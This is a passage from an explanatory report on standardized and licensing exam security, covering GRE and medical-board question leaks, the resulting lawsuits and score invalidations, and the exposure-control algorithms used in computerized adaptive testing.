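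The comparison could miss leaks in other sections and countries. ETS suspected that quantitative and analytical scores had not risen because candidates in the region already scored so highly that seeing questions in advance could add little, so the lack of a rise did not show that those questions were still secret. FairTest's Bob Schaeffer objected that people in the United States could read the same websites. If 2 per cent of American candidates had done so and gained 100 points each, the national average would have risen by only 2 points. ETS kept the computer version in every other country because it had found no similar evidence there.

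ETS wouldn't say when the answers first appeared online or when it noticed the scores rising, so outsiders can't tell how long the leak went undetected. Associated Press' *GRE Probe Reveals Online Answers* (2002) quoted a graduate adviser at the University of Texas who said that "every year" someone arrived from China with a high verbal score and little or no English. His remark suggests a long-standing problem, although candidates could also have raised their scores by memorising vocabulary.

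John Yopp, the ETS vice president responsible for the exam, said of securing the computer version in the affected places: "We couldn't find any solutions." From October 2002 ETS gave only a paper GRE there and used each form once. Candidates had been able to book a seat six days a week, but now had only two dates, 23 November and 15 March. ETS hoped to bring back the computer exam early in 2003, but it didn't return until August 2011.

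Using each test only once also depended on good records. ETS cancelled the scores of about 24,000 people after a 23 October sitting because it had mistakenly given them a test from 2005, according to China Economic Review's *Canceled GRE scores 'disaster' for Chinese students*. ETS assumed that candidates might still have access to the old questions, just as cram schools had kept archives of SAT forms.

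### The single-use GRE that ETS abandoned

ETS then planned to use each question only once. The revised exam would still run on computers but would no longer be adaptive, so everyone taking it on a given date would get the same questions. Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test* (2005) reported that it would be held on 29 dates a year, with all candidates starting at the same moment, whatever their time zone. Candidates who memorised the questions could therefore not have helped anyone who took the exam later.

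ETS postponed the launch from 2006 to 2007 and raised the number of dates to 35, compared with more than 250 test days a year under the existing system. In April 2007 it cancelled the plan, after four years of work and $12 million in spending, according to The Harvard Crimson. In a letter reposted by the blog Pitt Religious Studies (2007), ETS gave access for test takers as its main reason. The UCSD Guardian's *Test service revokes GRE changes* (2007) reported that ETS had opened 3,200 test centres and planned 1,800 more, but still couldn't guarantee a seat for everyone who wanted to take the exam that autumn.

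About 600,000 people took the GRE each year. Spread evenly, that is about 2,400 people a day over 250 days, or 17,000 a day over 35 dates. Even 17,000 is only five or six people per centre, so the shortage of seats probably came from autumn demand and from centres being in the wrong places. The supply of questions may have been less of an obstacle. At the $1 million that a new SAT form reportedly cost, 35 forms a year would have come to about $58 per candidate, although a GRE form may have cost more or less.

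Ben Baron, Kaplan's vice president for graduate programmes, pointed out that ETS still had its security problem. An ETS spokesman replied that it was monitoring scores around the world for major changes, the kind of evidence that had exposed the websites in 2002.

### Leaks within a day, and the current exam

By 2011 candidates had found ways around both the paper exam and the monitoring. A Reuters report in Arab News that year described Chinese students flying to Vietnam and the Philippines to take the computer version. They studied questions that other Chinese candidates had posted after taking the exam, mainly in North America and Southeast Asia. Volunteers assigned particular questions to the morning's candidates and published an edited list with answers by the end of the day. Even candidates taking the exam that afternoon could benefit.

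One chatroom organiser told users to follow a "score-control strategy", and candidates were advised to make five deliberate mistakes so that their scores would not attract attention. Nobody knows how many did so, but anyone who did would have made the leak harder to detect from average scores. Rotating pools every few weeks would not have stopped questions from spreading within hours.

The computer GRE returned to China, Taiwan and South Korea in August 2011 as part of a worldwide revision. ETS's *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* lists better security among the revision's aims. The new exam was again adaptive and was offered continuously in most countries. UNC Charlotte's *GRE Changes Testing for China, Iran* later noted that mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea had separate arrangements, and candidates in mainland China and Iran could not take the exam at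 home.

ETS now says it spends more than $50 million a year on security, covering home testing, test centres, identity checks, internet security, staff training, score reporting and statistical analysis. It doesn't say how much goes to the GRE. Much of this spending is for watching candidates. To counter memorisation, ETS creates what it calls "a significant number" of new questions each year, though it doesn't say how many or how long each one stays in use. It also rotates content by an undisclosed method and searches the internet daily for leaked material. Its statisticians track scores by test centre, country and region and look for unusual gains among people who retake the exam.

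## Licensing exams: organised recall in medicine, pharmacy and physical therapy

In the licensed professions, questions pass between people who know one another, whereas the websites that defeated the computerised GRE in East Asia mostly served strangers. Doctors, pharmacists and physical therapists in the United States must pass a national exam to get a state licence, and many doctors later take another exam to be certified in a specialty. Candidates for a specialty exam often work in the same hospitals as people who took it last year and people who will take it next year. A candidate who gets remembered questions from a senior colleague may feel obliged to supply some to a junior one, and the collection can grow for years without anyone selling it.

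Licensing exams also have fewer candidates than the SAT or the GRE to share the cost of new questions, so boards have a strong reason to reuse old ones.

### The Arora review course

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies doctors in internal medicine, the general medical care of adults, and in related specialties such as gastroenterology. It searches the internet for leaked exam questions. In 2009 it examined sample questions on the website of Arora Board Review, a New Jersey company that prepared doctors for the exams, and concluded that the company had copied questions still in use, according to *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Jaime Salas Rushford, M.D* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed.

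The board sued the company and its owner, Dr Rajender Arora, in December 2009. A court let it seize material without warning, and US marshals did so at Arora's home on 7 December. Doctors had paid between $1,000 and $1,495 for his courses (ABIM, 2010).

The company gave its customers questions that earlier customers had remembered, and urged them to send in the ones they remembered as soon as they finished the exam. This kind of recall is known as brain dumping. Because each class supplied questions for the next, Arora did not need to send employees to test centres the way Kaplan had for the GRE.

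On 9 June 2010 ABIM (2010) announced sanctions against 139 doctors for sharing or soliciting questions. It suspended the certificates of doctors who were already certified, for up to five years, and barred the others from its exams for at least a year. It also sent a letter of concern to every doctor it had reason to believe had taken the course, because none of them had reported it even though the operators had repeatedly told participants that the questions were real. The board removed hundreds of questions from its pool. Arora settled the next day. He accepted a permanent ban on collecting exam content and agreed that his company would never again offer a live course. He also paid damages, which ABIM (2010) said "cannot begin to cover" the cost of replacing the questions.

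The board did not say when the course began using live questions, but evidence from a later trial shows it was selling them by October 2008, 14 months before the seizure. About a month before her exam that November, a gastroenterologist, Dr Sarah Von Muller, paid Arora $480 for questions and promised to supply more afterwards. According to the trial judge's ruling, *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Von Muller* (Joyner, 2012), she sent him between 50 and 75 questions about ten months after the exam. That is at least a quarter as many as the roughly 200 different GRE questions that the 18 Kaplan employees recovered together.

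The board withdrew 77 gastroenterology questions as a result. Its finance chief put the cost at $3,926 per question, or at least $196,300 in total, based on 50 questions. The per-question estimate includes the cost of the investigation, which may be why it exceeds the National Academies' usual range of a few hundred to just under $3,000. A suitable question can also take several years to develop, and the exam committee had to meet three times in 2011 instead of twice. The jury awarded the board $91,114, less than half of its estimate.

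### The limits of copyright suits

Von Muller was one of five doctors the board sued in June 2010. The other four cases ended on jurisdictional grounds, according to the trial court's ruling in a sixth case, *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Jamie Salas Rushford, M.D* (Hayden, 2024). The sixth case took more than 11 years.

Dr Jaime Salas Rushford attended the Arora course in May 2009 and took the exam in Puerto Rico on 20 August. His colleague Dr Geraldine Luna had taken hers on 12 August, and she testified that she went through her questions with him by telephone that day. He emailed Arora pages of handwritten notes the same day, but disputes that they came from her. He had allegedly used a pseudonym, and the board identified him only in January 2012, after a tip from another test taker. It sought to revoke his certificate permanently. A panel of doctors reduced the penalty to a seven-year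 suspension in October 2014, and the board sued him the next day.

The board lost in the trial court in 2024 and on appeal in January 2026 because it could not prove copying. US law allows fixed "statutory" damages only if the owner registers a work in time, and the board had registered its 2009 questions a month after the emails, so it had to rely on 46 questions registered in 2007 and 2008 that, by its own account, it used again in 2009. But it never produced a copy of Luna's exam, and the 2009 stock seemed to contain thousands of questions, of which each candidate saw a few hundred at most. The court therefore found no more than a "bare possibility" that she had seen any of the 46. One of the three appeal judges thought an expert's comparison of the notes with the questions was enough to show that Salas Rushford might have had access to them.

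Drawing each candidate's questions from a large pool makes a recalled list less useful, but it also makes a leak harder to prove. A board can still prove one by showing exactly which questions each candidate received, but it then has to reveal some of them in court. ABIM had blacked out almost all of the thousands of pages it filed.

### Fifteen years of radiology recalls

Arora's customers left order forms and emails that the board could seize. Radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, shared their "recalls" for free, often with their teachers' knowledge.

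CNN reported the practice in January 2012 after a tip from Dr Matthew Webb, an Army captain who had also complained to the American Board of Radiology. *Behind the Story*, an interview with CNN's producer by IRE, an organisation for investigative journalists, reports that Webb's training programme in San Antonio had dismissed him and that he wanted to be reinstated. This gave him a motive to embarrass the programme, but the producer said that all his allegations about the recalls checked out. The recall files contained at least 15 years of questions and answers.

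Residents decided before the exam who would memorise which section, then met afterwards to write down what they remembered. Some offered online to trade their programme's file for another's. The Army confirmed that faculty knew and said a few of them had arranged the use of recalled tests, according to Radiology Business' *Army Medical Students Cheated on Rad Board Exam, CNN Reports*.

The recalls were valuable because the board kept reusing questions. Yee's *Controversy erupts over CNN article on board 'recalls'* reports that the board's executive director, Gary Becker, told CNN that about half the exam was the same from year to year. He also acknowledged that the board had not changed its test for about ten years. Suppose a resident can answer 60 per cent of new questions and has memorised all the repeated ones. With half the exam repeated, the resident scores 80 per cent. Dermatology residents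 also passed on recalls, but their board repeated only about 20 per cent of its questions, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The same resident would score 68 per cent on that exam. Both figures assume perfect recall, but the accuracy of the files depended on the memories of the residents who compiled them.

Nobody counted the residents who used recalls. Dr Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who defended the practice, thought that probably every academic centre in the country had a file of them. Becker called the practice cheating, but the reports mention no voided scores or revoked certificates. Punishing every user would have meant questioning the credentials of much of the profession.

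AuntMinnie's *CNN finds evidence of board exam cheating* noted that the board had sent training programmes a new security policy in April 2011, nine months before the broadcast. The board had also been replacing its exams with computer-based ones since 2007. Health Imaging's *ABR cracks down on exam recalls* reported that the new case-based exam would begin in 2013. Becker said it would test whether doctors could interpret images and not just memorise facts.

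Many radiologists found the word "cheating" unfair because the board had known about recalls for years. One forum poster argued that the files had in practice become the study guide because the board had never published one. Candidates had still agreed in writing not to share questions, but the board weakened the rule by not enforcing it while reusing half the exam.

The new exams replaced an oral exam in which examiners assessed each candidate face to face. In a 2014–15 survey, 91 per cent of programme directors considered the oral exam a better test of readiness for practice than the new core exam, according to *Relative United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Performance by Specialty*. Changing an exam's format can make an archive of old questions useless, but it may also change what the exam measures.

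### Physical therapy: from a ban on four countries to fixed dates for everyone

The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) runs the exam that physical therapists need for a US licence. Until 2011 it offered the exam continuously, as ETS did with the computerised GRE.

After 11 July 2010, the federation stopped accepting registrations from graduates of programmes in Egypt, India, Pakistan and the Philippines. Its notice, reproduced in Visalaw's *Physical Therapists from Several Counties to Be Barred*, cited "pervasive, ongoing security breaches" and promised those graduates a separate exam. According to The Varsitarian's *Filipino PTs can't take US board exam*, the federation said forensic analysis and investigation had found that a significant number of graduates had systematically shared recalled questions. It is unclear how long the sharing had gone on.

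In the Philippines alone, the ban affected 800 to 900 of the 1,900 graduates who had passed the country's annual licensing exam, according to *POEA sees drop in PT deployment until 2011* (Howard, 2011). Dr Rey Matias, who chaired the Philippine board for the profession, told GMA News that the cause was recalled questions, not a leak. If so, nobody need have stolen a paper, which matters when assigning blame, but the exam's validity suffers about as much because an accurately remembered question helps the next candidate as much as a stolen one.

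NTUC Phl's *US lifts test ban on Pinoy physical therapy graduates* (2010) reported in October that the federation had lifted the ban after three months. But graduates of the four countries' programmes had to take the separate exam, by then called the NPTE-i. Three graduates of Philippine programmes challenged that requirement in Georgia, and on 9 February 2011 a judge barred the state board and the federation from enforcing it there. The judge found that the board had skipped the formal rule-making procedure and exceeded its legal authority, but did not decide whether the policy violated the graduates' rights to due process and equal protection.

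Within a month the federation had changed the exam schedule for everyone. On 9 March Visalaw Healthcare (2011) published its explanation of the dispute. Continuous testing for physical therapists would end on 30 June, and all candidates would then choose from three dates, 7 September, 20 October and 5 December, with five dates in 2012. Layton and Mueller, two of the federation's managers, report that physical therapist assistants, who take their own version, moved to fixed dates in 2012.

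FSBPT said that fixed test dates would allow it to keep previously compromised questions out of each exam. With continuous testing, a board that discovers a leak must withdraw the question while people are still taking the exam. When everyone takes the exam on one day, the board has weeks to search for leaks and assemble the next form without the questions it knows are compromised.

A fixed window helps less if it lasts several days. ABIM gave its 2009 exam in Puerto Rico on ten dates between 11 and 27 August, so Luna's alleged telephone call could have helped someone taking it eight days later. Limiting the dates also doesn't protect questions that return in later years, as the radiology recalls showed. A board gets the full benefit only if it holds the exam on a single day and replaces most of the questions before the next one.

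Fixed test dates make candidates wait. Five evenly spaced dates a year are 73 days apart, so a candidate who became ready at a random time would wait about five weeks on average. Mueller and Newman answered complaints about this on the federation's behalf in *Does Fixed-Date Testing Disadvantage NPTE Candidates?* They reported that candidates now took the exam closer to graduation and that first-time pass rates had held steady. But the federation was assessing its own policy, and steady pass rates are weak evidence about security. If only a minority of first-time candidates had used recalled questions, ending the leak would barely have changed the overall rate.

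### The Nepal-linked scores of 2024

Doctors who want to practise in the United States, including those who trained abroad, take the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). On 31 January 2024 the USMLE programme announced that it was investigating "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal", in a statement quoted by MaroonMed, a website that collected documents from the case. The programme invalidated the scores of 832 people.

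Many candidates from Nepal had scored much higher and answered faster than average, according to Awesome Capital (2024), which reposted a press report. Recognising a question saves time, as it did for students with the SAT booklets. But high scores and fast answers do not prove that a particular person cheated, since a strong candidate may also be quick. It is unclear how long questions had been circulating before the programme acted.

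Dr Latika Giri, a graduate from Kathmandu, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops the exam, on 12 February. According to MDedge's *Nepali IMG Sues NBME for Invalidating USMLE Scores in Cheating Scandal*, she said the board normally tells suspected candidates its concerns and treats their scores as valid while they respond and appeal. This time, she said, it had invalidated the scores first, on "the explicit basis that they were associated with Nepal".

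On 23 February, Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores while the case continued. MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that he called doing so "a danger the public should not be forced to shoulder". He also declined to let Giri sue on behalf of all 832, according to MaroonMed's *Giri v. National Board of Medical Examiners (1:24-cv-00410)*. The plaintiffs then amended their complaint to ask for $80 million, about $96,000 for each person affected.

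Cooper dismissed the case on 27 January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reported that he found that Giri and her fellow plaintiff, Dr Swechha Shrestha, had waived their claims by signing release forms before they filed the amended complaint. Cooper also held that they had not stated a valid claim of discrimination.

### Honest candidates and the duty to the public

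Nobody has shown that all 832 candidates had seen questions in advance. If one in ten had not seen any, about 83 honest doctors lost valid scores. The Hospitalist reported that more than 2,700 people signed a petition asking the USMLE programme to make clear that it did not mean to malign every physician from Nepal.

The boards argue in their defence that a licence protects patients, who can't check whether their doctor passed honestly. A board also needs less evidence to doubt a score than to call someone a cheat. If a group's results are unreliable and the board can't tell which members had help, it can reasonably test all of them again, provided it doesn't treat them as guilty. Giri's complaint about procedure is still fair, because candidates who can see the evidence may be able to explain it. But leaving doubtful scores in place during 832 separate inquiries would have let some unqualified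 people apply for hospital posts with them.

A retake is fairer the sooner an honest candidate can take it. The physical therapy ban was harsh by this standard, because the affected graduates had no exam to take for three months. It also applied to new graduates because of where they had studied, even if they had never seen a live question, while candidates trained elsewhere could still register even if they had obtained the same lists. The federation later moved to fixed dates for all, which spread the inconvenience across everyone and stopped candidates from any country from cheating this way.

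A board can also hold scores while it investigates. In an account on FSBPT's website, another licensing body described a breach in its March 2010 exam. One school reported that a student had copied questions. The body noticed that the group's performance had shifted by 5 per cent since the previous year, with some items suddenly very easy and others harder. It withheld the scores of the school's candidates while it investigated. Honest students there had to wait, but the body had not yet declared their results invalid.

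ABIM could punish individuals because Arora's records showed who had bought or sent questions, although even with those records it did not identify Salas Rushford until 2012. When candidates share questions by telephone or in private groups, a board may have only their answers as evidence. Cooper dismissed the Nepal case on the basis of the releases and the discrimination claims, so the ruling did not establish how many of the 832 had seen the questions in advance.

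## How adaptive tests limit the use of each question

A licensing board can protect its questions by moving candidates to fixed dates, but an exam that people can take on any day needs other protection. The GRE tests that Kaplan's employees took overlapped partly because of how an adaptive test picks its questions. Since the 1980s, test specialists have developed methods, called exposure control, that limit how often the software shows each question.

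### Why the software keeps picking the same items

The software keeps a running estimate of the candidate's ability, which usually starts at the average. The simplest rule is to pick the item that provides the most information at the current estimate, where information measures how much an answer narrows down the candidate's ability. On the two-parameter curve introduced earlier, an item's information is

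I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

P × (1 − P) is largest, at one quarter, when the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly, so an item is most useful for people whose ability matches its difficulty. Discrimination matters even more because the formula squares it. The maximum information from an item with a discrimination of 2 is 16 times that from an item with a discrimination of 0.5.

Han and Huh illustrate the effect with four items in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula above to these items.

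| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Information at θ = 0.5 | Information at θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The software picks item 1 for a candidate with an estimated ability of 0.5 and item 2 for one at 1.5. It never picks item 4 for anyone with an estimated ability between −3 and 3, because some other item always provides more information. Han and Huh call this kind of selection "greedy". When they simulated 2,000 test takers who each answered 20 questions from a pool of 400, more than half the pool went unused.

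Questions are reused most at the start of the test. Everyone begins with the same ability estimate, so everyone gets the same first question. The second question depends only on whether the first answer was right, so there are two possibilities for the second question and at most four for the third. Without some further rule, the first three questions of every test come from a set of no more than seven.

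Overused items are the most likely to leak, and unused items waste money. If half of a 500-item pool goes unused and each item cost $1,000 to develop, the testing body has spent $250,000 on the unused items.

### Exposure rates and the overlap formula

If each person answers L questions from a pool of n, the exposure rates of all the questions add up to L, so their average is L/n. With a pool of 500 and a test of 30 questions, the average is 6 per cent whatever method the software uses to choose them. A better method can only spread the exposure more evenly.

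Test overlap depends on that spread. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, derived the relationship for tests of fixed length. When the number of test takers is large, the derivation is short:

1. The chance that two randomly chosen test takers both see item i is rᵢ².
2. Adding these chances over the whole pool gives the average number of items the two share, Σrᵢ². Dividing by L gives the overlap, Σrᵢ²/L.
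3. The variance of the exposure rates, S², is the average of their squares minus the square of their average: S² = Σrᵢ²/n − (L/n)². Therefore Σrᵢ² = nS² + L²/n.
4. Dividing by L gives the formula:

overlap = (n/L) × S² + L/n

This slightly overstates the true overlap. In a simulation of 7,000 tests, the error was about 0.01 percentage points.

If the software used all 500 items equally, the variance would be zero and the overlap 6 per cent, so two test takers would share about 2 of their 30 questions. A variance of 0.01 means that exposure rates typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. The overlap would then be 16.7 × 0.01 + 0.06, or about 23 per cent, and two test takers would share about 7 questions. A candidate who memorised the whole test could help a friend with almost four times as many questions as under equal use.

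Enlarging the pool does little to reduce overlap if the software keeps picking the same questions. Chen and colleagues reproduce a 1998 simulation by the researcher Chang in which doubling the pool from 360 to 720 questions, with no exposure control, cut the overlap of a 30-question test only from 37 to 34 per cent.

### Random choice among the best few

The easiest remedy is to make the selection partly random. In the method that Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989, the software picks each question at random from the few available items, say five, that rank highest by information. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (Stocking, 1993), an ETS report from the year the adaptive GRE began, described randomisation as popular.

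If the test draws each question at random from the five most informative items, the best first item is shown to 20 per cent of test-takers instead of all of them. But an item that isn't drawn stays in the pool, and if the ability estimate hasn't changed much, it will be among the best five again. After four such draws, the chance that it has appeared is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. The method therefore sets no maximum on an item's exposure. Han and Huh found that it lowered the highest exposure rate only slightly in their simulation, although it reduced precision by almost nothing.

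Using randomness only at the start works even less well. McBride and Martin's 1983 scheme chose at random among the best five items for the first question, four for the second, three for the third and two for the fourth, then always picked the best. It lowered the overlap in Chang's 360-item simulation only from 37 to 36 per cent. The size of the group also matters. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes studies in which groups of six items kept exposure under control and groups of three did not. It also cites Stocking and Lewis's criticism that a testing body can find the right group size for its own pool only by trial and error.

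### The Sympson-Hetter filter

Sympson and Hetter published a method in 1985 that sets an explicit cap on each item's exposure. It treats selecting an item and showing it as separate events. The software selects an item because it is the most informative one available, then runs a lottery to decide whether the candidate actually gets it:

P(shown) = P(selected) × P(shown, if selected)

The testing body sets a cap, r, on the share of test takers who may see any one item. If the software selects an item for a share of test takers no larger than r, the item always passes the lottery. Otherwise, its chance of passing is r / P(selected). With a cap of 20 per cent, an item selected for 60 per cent of test takers has a one-in-three chance of being shown each time it is selected. When an item fails the lottery, the software sets it aside for the rest of that person's test and tries the next best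 one.

But P(selected) changes as soon as the lotteries begin. In this example, 40 per cent of test takers lose the lottery for the popular item, and the software has to offer them something else. Suppose they all have the same second-best item, which the software previously selected for 15 per cent of test takers. The software now selects it for 55 per cent, so it also needs a lottery, with about a 36 per cent chance of being given. Test takers who lose that lottery move on to a third item.

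According to van der Linden and Veldkamp's *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (2002), nobody can calculate the final lottery chances directly. Instead, the testing body simulates thousands of tests, records how often the software selects each item, adjusts the chances and simulates again until the exposure rates settle near the cap. It must repeat this process if it adds or removes even one item, or if the mix of candidates changes substantially.

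The cap also limits the overlap. If no rᵢ is above r, then rᵢ² is never more than r × rᵢ, so Σrᵢ² is at most r × L. Dividing by L gives an average overlap of at most r. A 20 per cent cap therefore keeps the average overlap to 20 per cent or less, and in practice it is usually lower. The cap can't be lower than L/n, because the n exposure rates must add up to L.

Chen and colleagues simulated a 20-question test drawn from 360 ACT mathematics items. Without controls, the average overlap was 30 per cent, and 61 per cent of the items went unused. Requiring a fixed mix of topics lowered the overlap to 26 per cent but raised the unused share slightly, to 63 per cent. Adding a Sympson-Hetter cap of 20 per cent reduced the overlap to 9.7 per cent and the unused share to 22 per cent.

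A cap on how often each question appears doesn't require the software to use the whole pool. If each test has 30 questions and no question can appear in more than 20 per cent of tests, 150 questions are enough to supply every candidate, so the other 350 in a pool of 500 could go unused.

### Limits for each level of ability

The Sympson-Hetter cap applies to test takers as a whole, so it can miss heavy exposure within one group. If the software gives a very hard item to the strongest 10 per cent of candidates and to nobody else, the item's overall exposure rate is 10 per cent. That is below a 20 per cent cap, yet every strong candidate sees the item. A coaching school that sends expert test takers, as Kaplan did, would collect it every time.

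*Controlling Item Exposure Conditional on Ability in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Lewis, 1998) addressed this by giving each item a separate lottery chance at each level of ability. The testing body can also choose a different cap on exposure for each level. The simulations take more work, because a pool of 500 items with ten ability levels needs 5,000 values instead of 500.

Their method also replaces the series of lotteries with a single draw. Suppose the three best items have chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 of passing. The software would show the first with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the third with the remaining 0.35. It can calculate these probabilities in advance and choose an item with one random number.

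In Chang's simulation of the finer control, each test had 30 questions from a pool of 360, so the overlap couldn't fall below 8.3 per cent. The target for the highest exposure rate was 10 per cent.

| Method | Highest exposure rate | Average overlap | Largest overlap between any two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Random choice for the first four questions | 72% | 36% | 100% |
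| Sympson-Hetter | 14% | 10% | 60% |
| Stocking and Lewis, by ability level | 10% | 9% | 33% |

The two capped methods have almost the same average overlap, but under Sympson-Hetter at least one pair of test takers still shared 18 of their 30 questions. The average is low because it includes many pairs with very different abilities, who would share few items anyway. For a candidate with a friend of similar ability, the relevant figure is the overlap between test takers at that level. In the larger pool of 720 items, the largest overlap under Sympson-Hetter was 83 per cent, though the average was again 10 per cent.

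Limiting exposure by ability level works less well in live tests than in simulations. The testing body knows each simulated person's true ability, but in a live test the software has only an estimate, which can be far off after two or three questions. According to Georgiadou and colleagues, Stocking and Lewis later found that this gap kept them from reaching their targets for each level. They switched to setting the lotteries by estimated ability, which solved only part of the problem.

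### Saving the sharpest items for later

Chang and Ying questioned the rule of picking the most informative item. Early in a test the ability estimate is unreliable, and a highly discriminating item is informative only for people whose ability is close to its difficulty. Suppose the software estimates a candidate's ability at 1.5 when it is really 0.5. In the four-item example, it picks item 2, which would provide 0.79 units of information at an ability of 1.5 but provides only 0.18 at 0.5. Item 4 would have provided 0.05 or 0.06 at either ability. Using item 2 so early exposes one of the pool's best questions for little gain.

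Their method, published in 1999, sorts the pool into layers by discrimination and starts with the least discriminating. With 90 items and a nine-question test, the software might draw the first three questions from the 30 least discriminating items, the next three from the middle 30 and the last three from the top 30. Within a layer, the software ignores discrimination and picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the test-taker's ability. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, say that the 1999 method attracted more attention than any other recent proposal for making adaptive tests more secure. In Han and Huh's simulation, the method kept every item's exposure below 20 per cent without a lottery.

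The method can leave the top layer short of easy questions if it sorts the pool by discrimination alone, because hard questions tend to be more discriminating. Chang and two colleagues corrected this in 2001 by grouping the questions by difficulty first and then sorting each group by discrimination. If the pool is small compared with the length of the test, some questions still appear too often, because the method doesn't cap how often each one is used. Other researchers have therefore combined it with the Sympson-Hetter filter. The method also assumes that every test has the same length, since the software has to know when to move up a layer.

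### Deciding in advance which items a person may see

Van der Linden and Veldkamp moved the lottery to before the test. For each new candidate, the software randomly decides which items in the pool are eligible, and it cannot use the others at any point in that person's test.

The chances come from the exam's own records instead of a long series of simulations. After each test the software compares an item's actual exposure rate with the cap and adjusts its chance of being eligible. In the simplest case the new chance is

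new chance = old chance × r / actual exposure rate

with a maximum of 1. If an item has always been eligible, 40 per cent of candidates have seen it and the cap is 25 per cent, its chance of being eligible for the next person drops to 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5 per cent. If its exposure later falls below 25 per cent, the chance rises again.

The remaining items still have to make up a test with the right mix of topics and question types. Before each question, the software therefore assembles a complete "shadow test" from the eligible items that satisfies all the rules and includes the questions the candidate has already answered. It then picks the most informative unanswered item from this shadow test. If the lottery has removed too many items to build a valid test, the software ignores the lottery for that candidate and corrects the exposure rates later.

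Van der Linden and Veldkamp tried this on a former pool of 753 items for the LSAT, the law school admission test, in a study funded by the Law School Admission Council. Some items share a reading passage or a description of a case, and the method controlled the exposure of each passage or case as a whole, which left 353 units to control. They simulated 10,000 people taking a 50-question adaptive version that had to satisfy 433 rules about content. Without exposure control, 38 units went over the 25 per cent cap, and their average exposure rate was 70 per cent. With it, every unit stayed under the cap except for a few random excesses of less than one percentage point, and the rates settled after about 1,000 test takers.

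Because the chances adjust automatically, a testing body can replace questions without stopping the exam. It can also set lower caps for questions that are easy to memorise or for places where leaks are more likely. Both options would have been useful to ETS during its troubles with the GRE in East Asia. *Conditional item-exposure control in adaptive testing using item-ineligibility probabilities* extends the method to separate ability levels, and *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Choi, 2020) makes the chances respond faster to the observed rates. Some newer exams limit the use of each question with bandit algorithms, which learn from past results which questions to favour.

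### What security costs in precision

Each of these methods sometimes gives a candidate a less informative question than the best one available. The resulting loss of precision can be calculated, because the information from separate questions adds up and the standard error of the final estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. If exposure control reduces the total by 10 per cent, the standard error rises by about 5 per cent. The test would have to be about 11 per cent longer to make up for this, or 33 questions instead of 30.

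The loss of precision depends mainly on whether the pool contains good substitutes for the restricted questions. The LSAT simulation found a negligible loss, since only 38 of 353 units needed their use restricted and the rest of the pool could fill in for them. Han and Huh's pool of 400 had fewer substitutes at the extremes of difficulty. When they capped exposure at 20 per cent within each of six ability groups, the standard error rose sharply for candidates with abilities below −1.5 or above 1.5, who make up about 13 per cent of a normally distributed population. A 20-question test with that cap needs at least 100 different questions for each group. The pool did not have 100 very hard or 100 very easy questions, so the software had to give those candidates questions of the wrong difficulty.

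Better use of the pool doesn't always reduce precision. Leroux, Lopez and colleagues (2013) compared a newer "progressive-restricted" method with random choice among the best few, the Sympson-Hetter filter and no control in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*. The newer method chooses the first questions largely by chance, relies on chance less as the ability estimate improves, and blocks any item that has reached its cap. It used nearly all the items in both a large and a small pool, while the other three procedures used about 52 per cent or less of the large pool and 80 per cent or less of the small one. It also had the least overlap between tests, with precision similar to the others'. It needed no preliminary simulations, and its tests were shorter on average than those under Sympson-Hetter.

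These results come from simulations in which every test taker answers as the statistical model predicts and none has seen any of the questions before. The studies therefore measure how well each method spreads exposure across questions and how much precision it loses, but not how many leaks it prevents.

### Rationing a question that has already leaked

An exposure cap limits how many people see an item, but not what they do afterwards. If 10,000 candidates a month take an exam with a 20 per cent cap, up to 2,000 of them see the same item, and any one of them could post it online that evening. Zara's warning that a single showing to the wrong candidate can be enough applies as much to an item with a 1 per cent exposure rate as to one at the cap.

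The software keeps showing a question at the same rate after it leaks, so under a 20 per cent cap, up to one candidate in five gets a question whose answer may be online. The cap limits the damage from one leaked question, but it doesn't help against someone who collects many, because spreading exposure more evenly also gives each informer a greater variety of questions to pass on.

Leaks can also make the caps less effective. The Sympson-Hetter values come from simulations that assume a certain spread of ability among the candidates. If many candidates have preknowledge, their estimated ability rises and the software selects hard items more often than the simulations predicted, so more people than intended may see those items. The eligibility lotteries would bring the rates back down, but they don't distinguish leaked items from items that are selected often for other reasons.

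Georgiadou and colleagues treat detecting exposed items as a separate approach, which uses statistics on candidates' answers. When a testing body finds a leaked item, its exposure control method affects how quickly it can respond. Van der Linden and Veldkamp point out that their method lets the testing body delete the item while the exam continues, and the exposure rates of the other items adjust. With Sympson-Hetter, the testing body would have to withdraw the whole pool and simulate new control values before using it again.

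## How many leaks expose a pool, and how often pools are rotated

Exposure caps limit how often the software shows each question, but every candidate still sees some of the pool. How long the pool stays secret depends on how many candidates pass on what they remember and how soon the testing body replaces the questions.

### How many informers it takes to copy a pool

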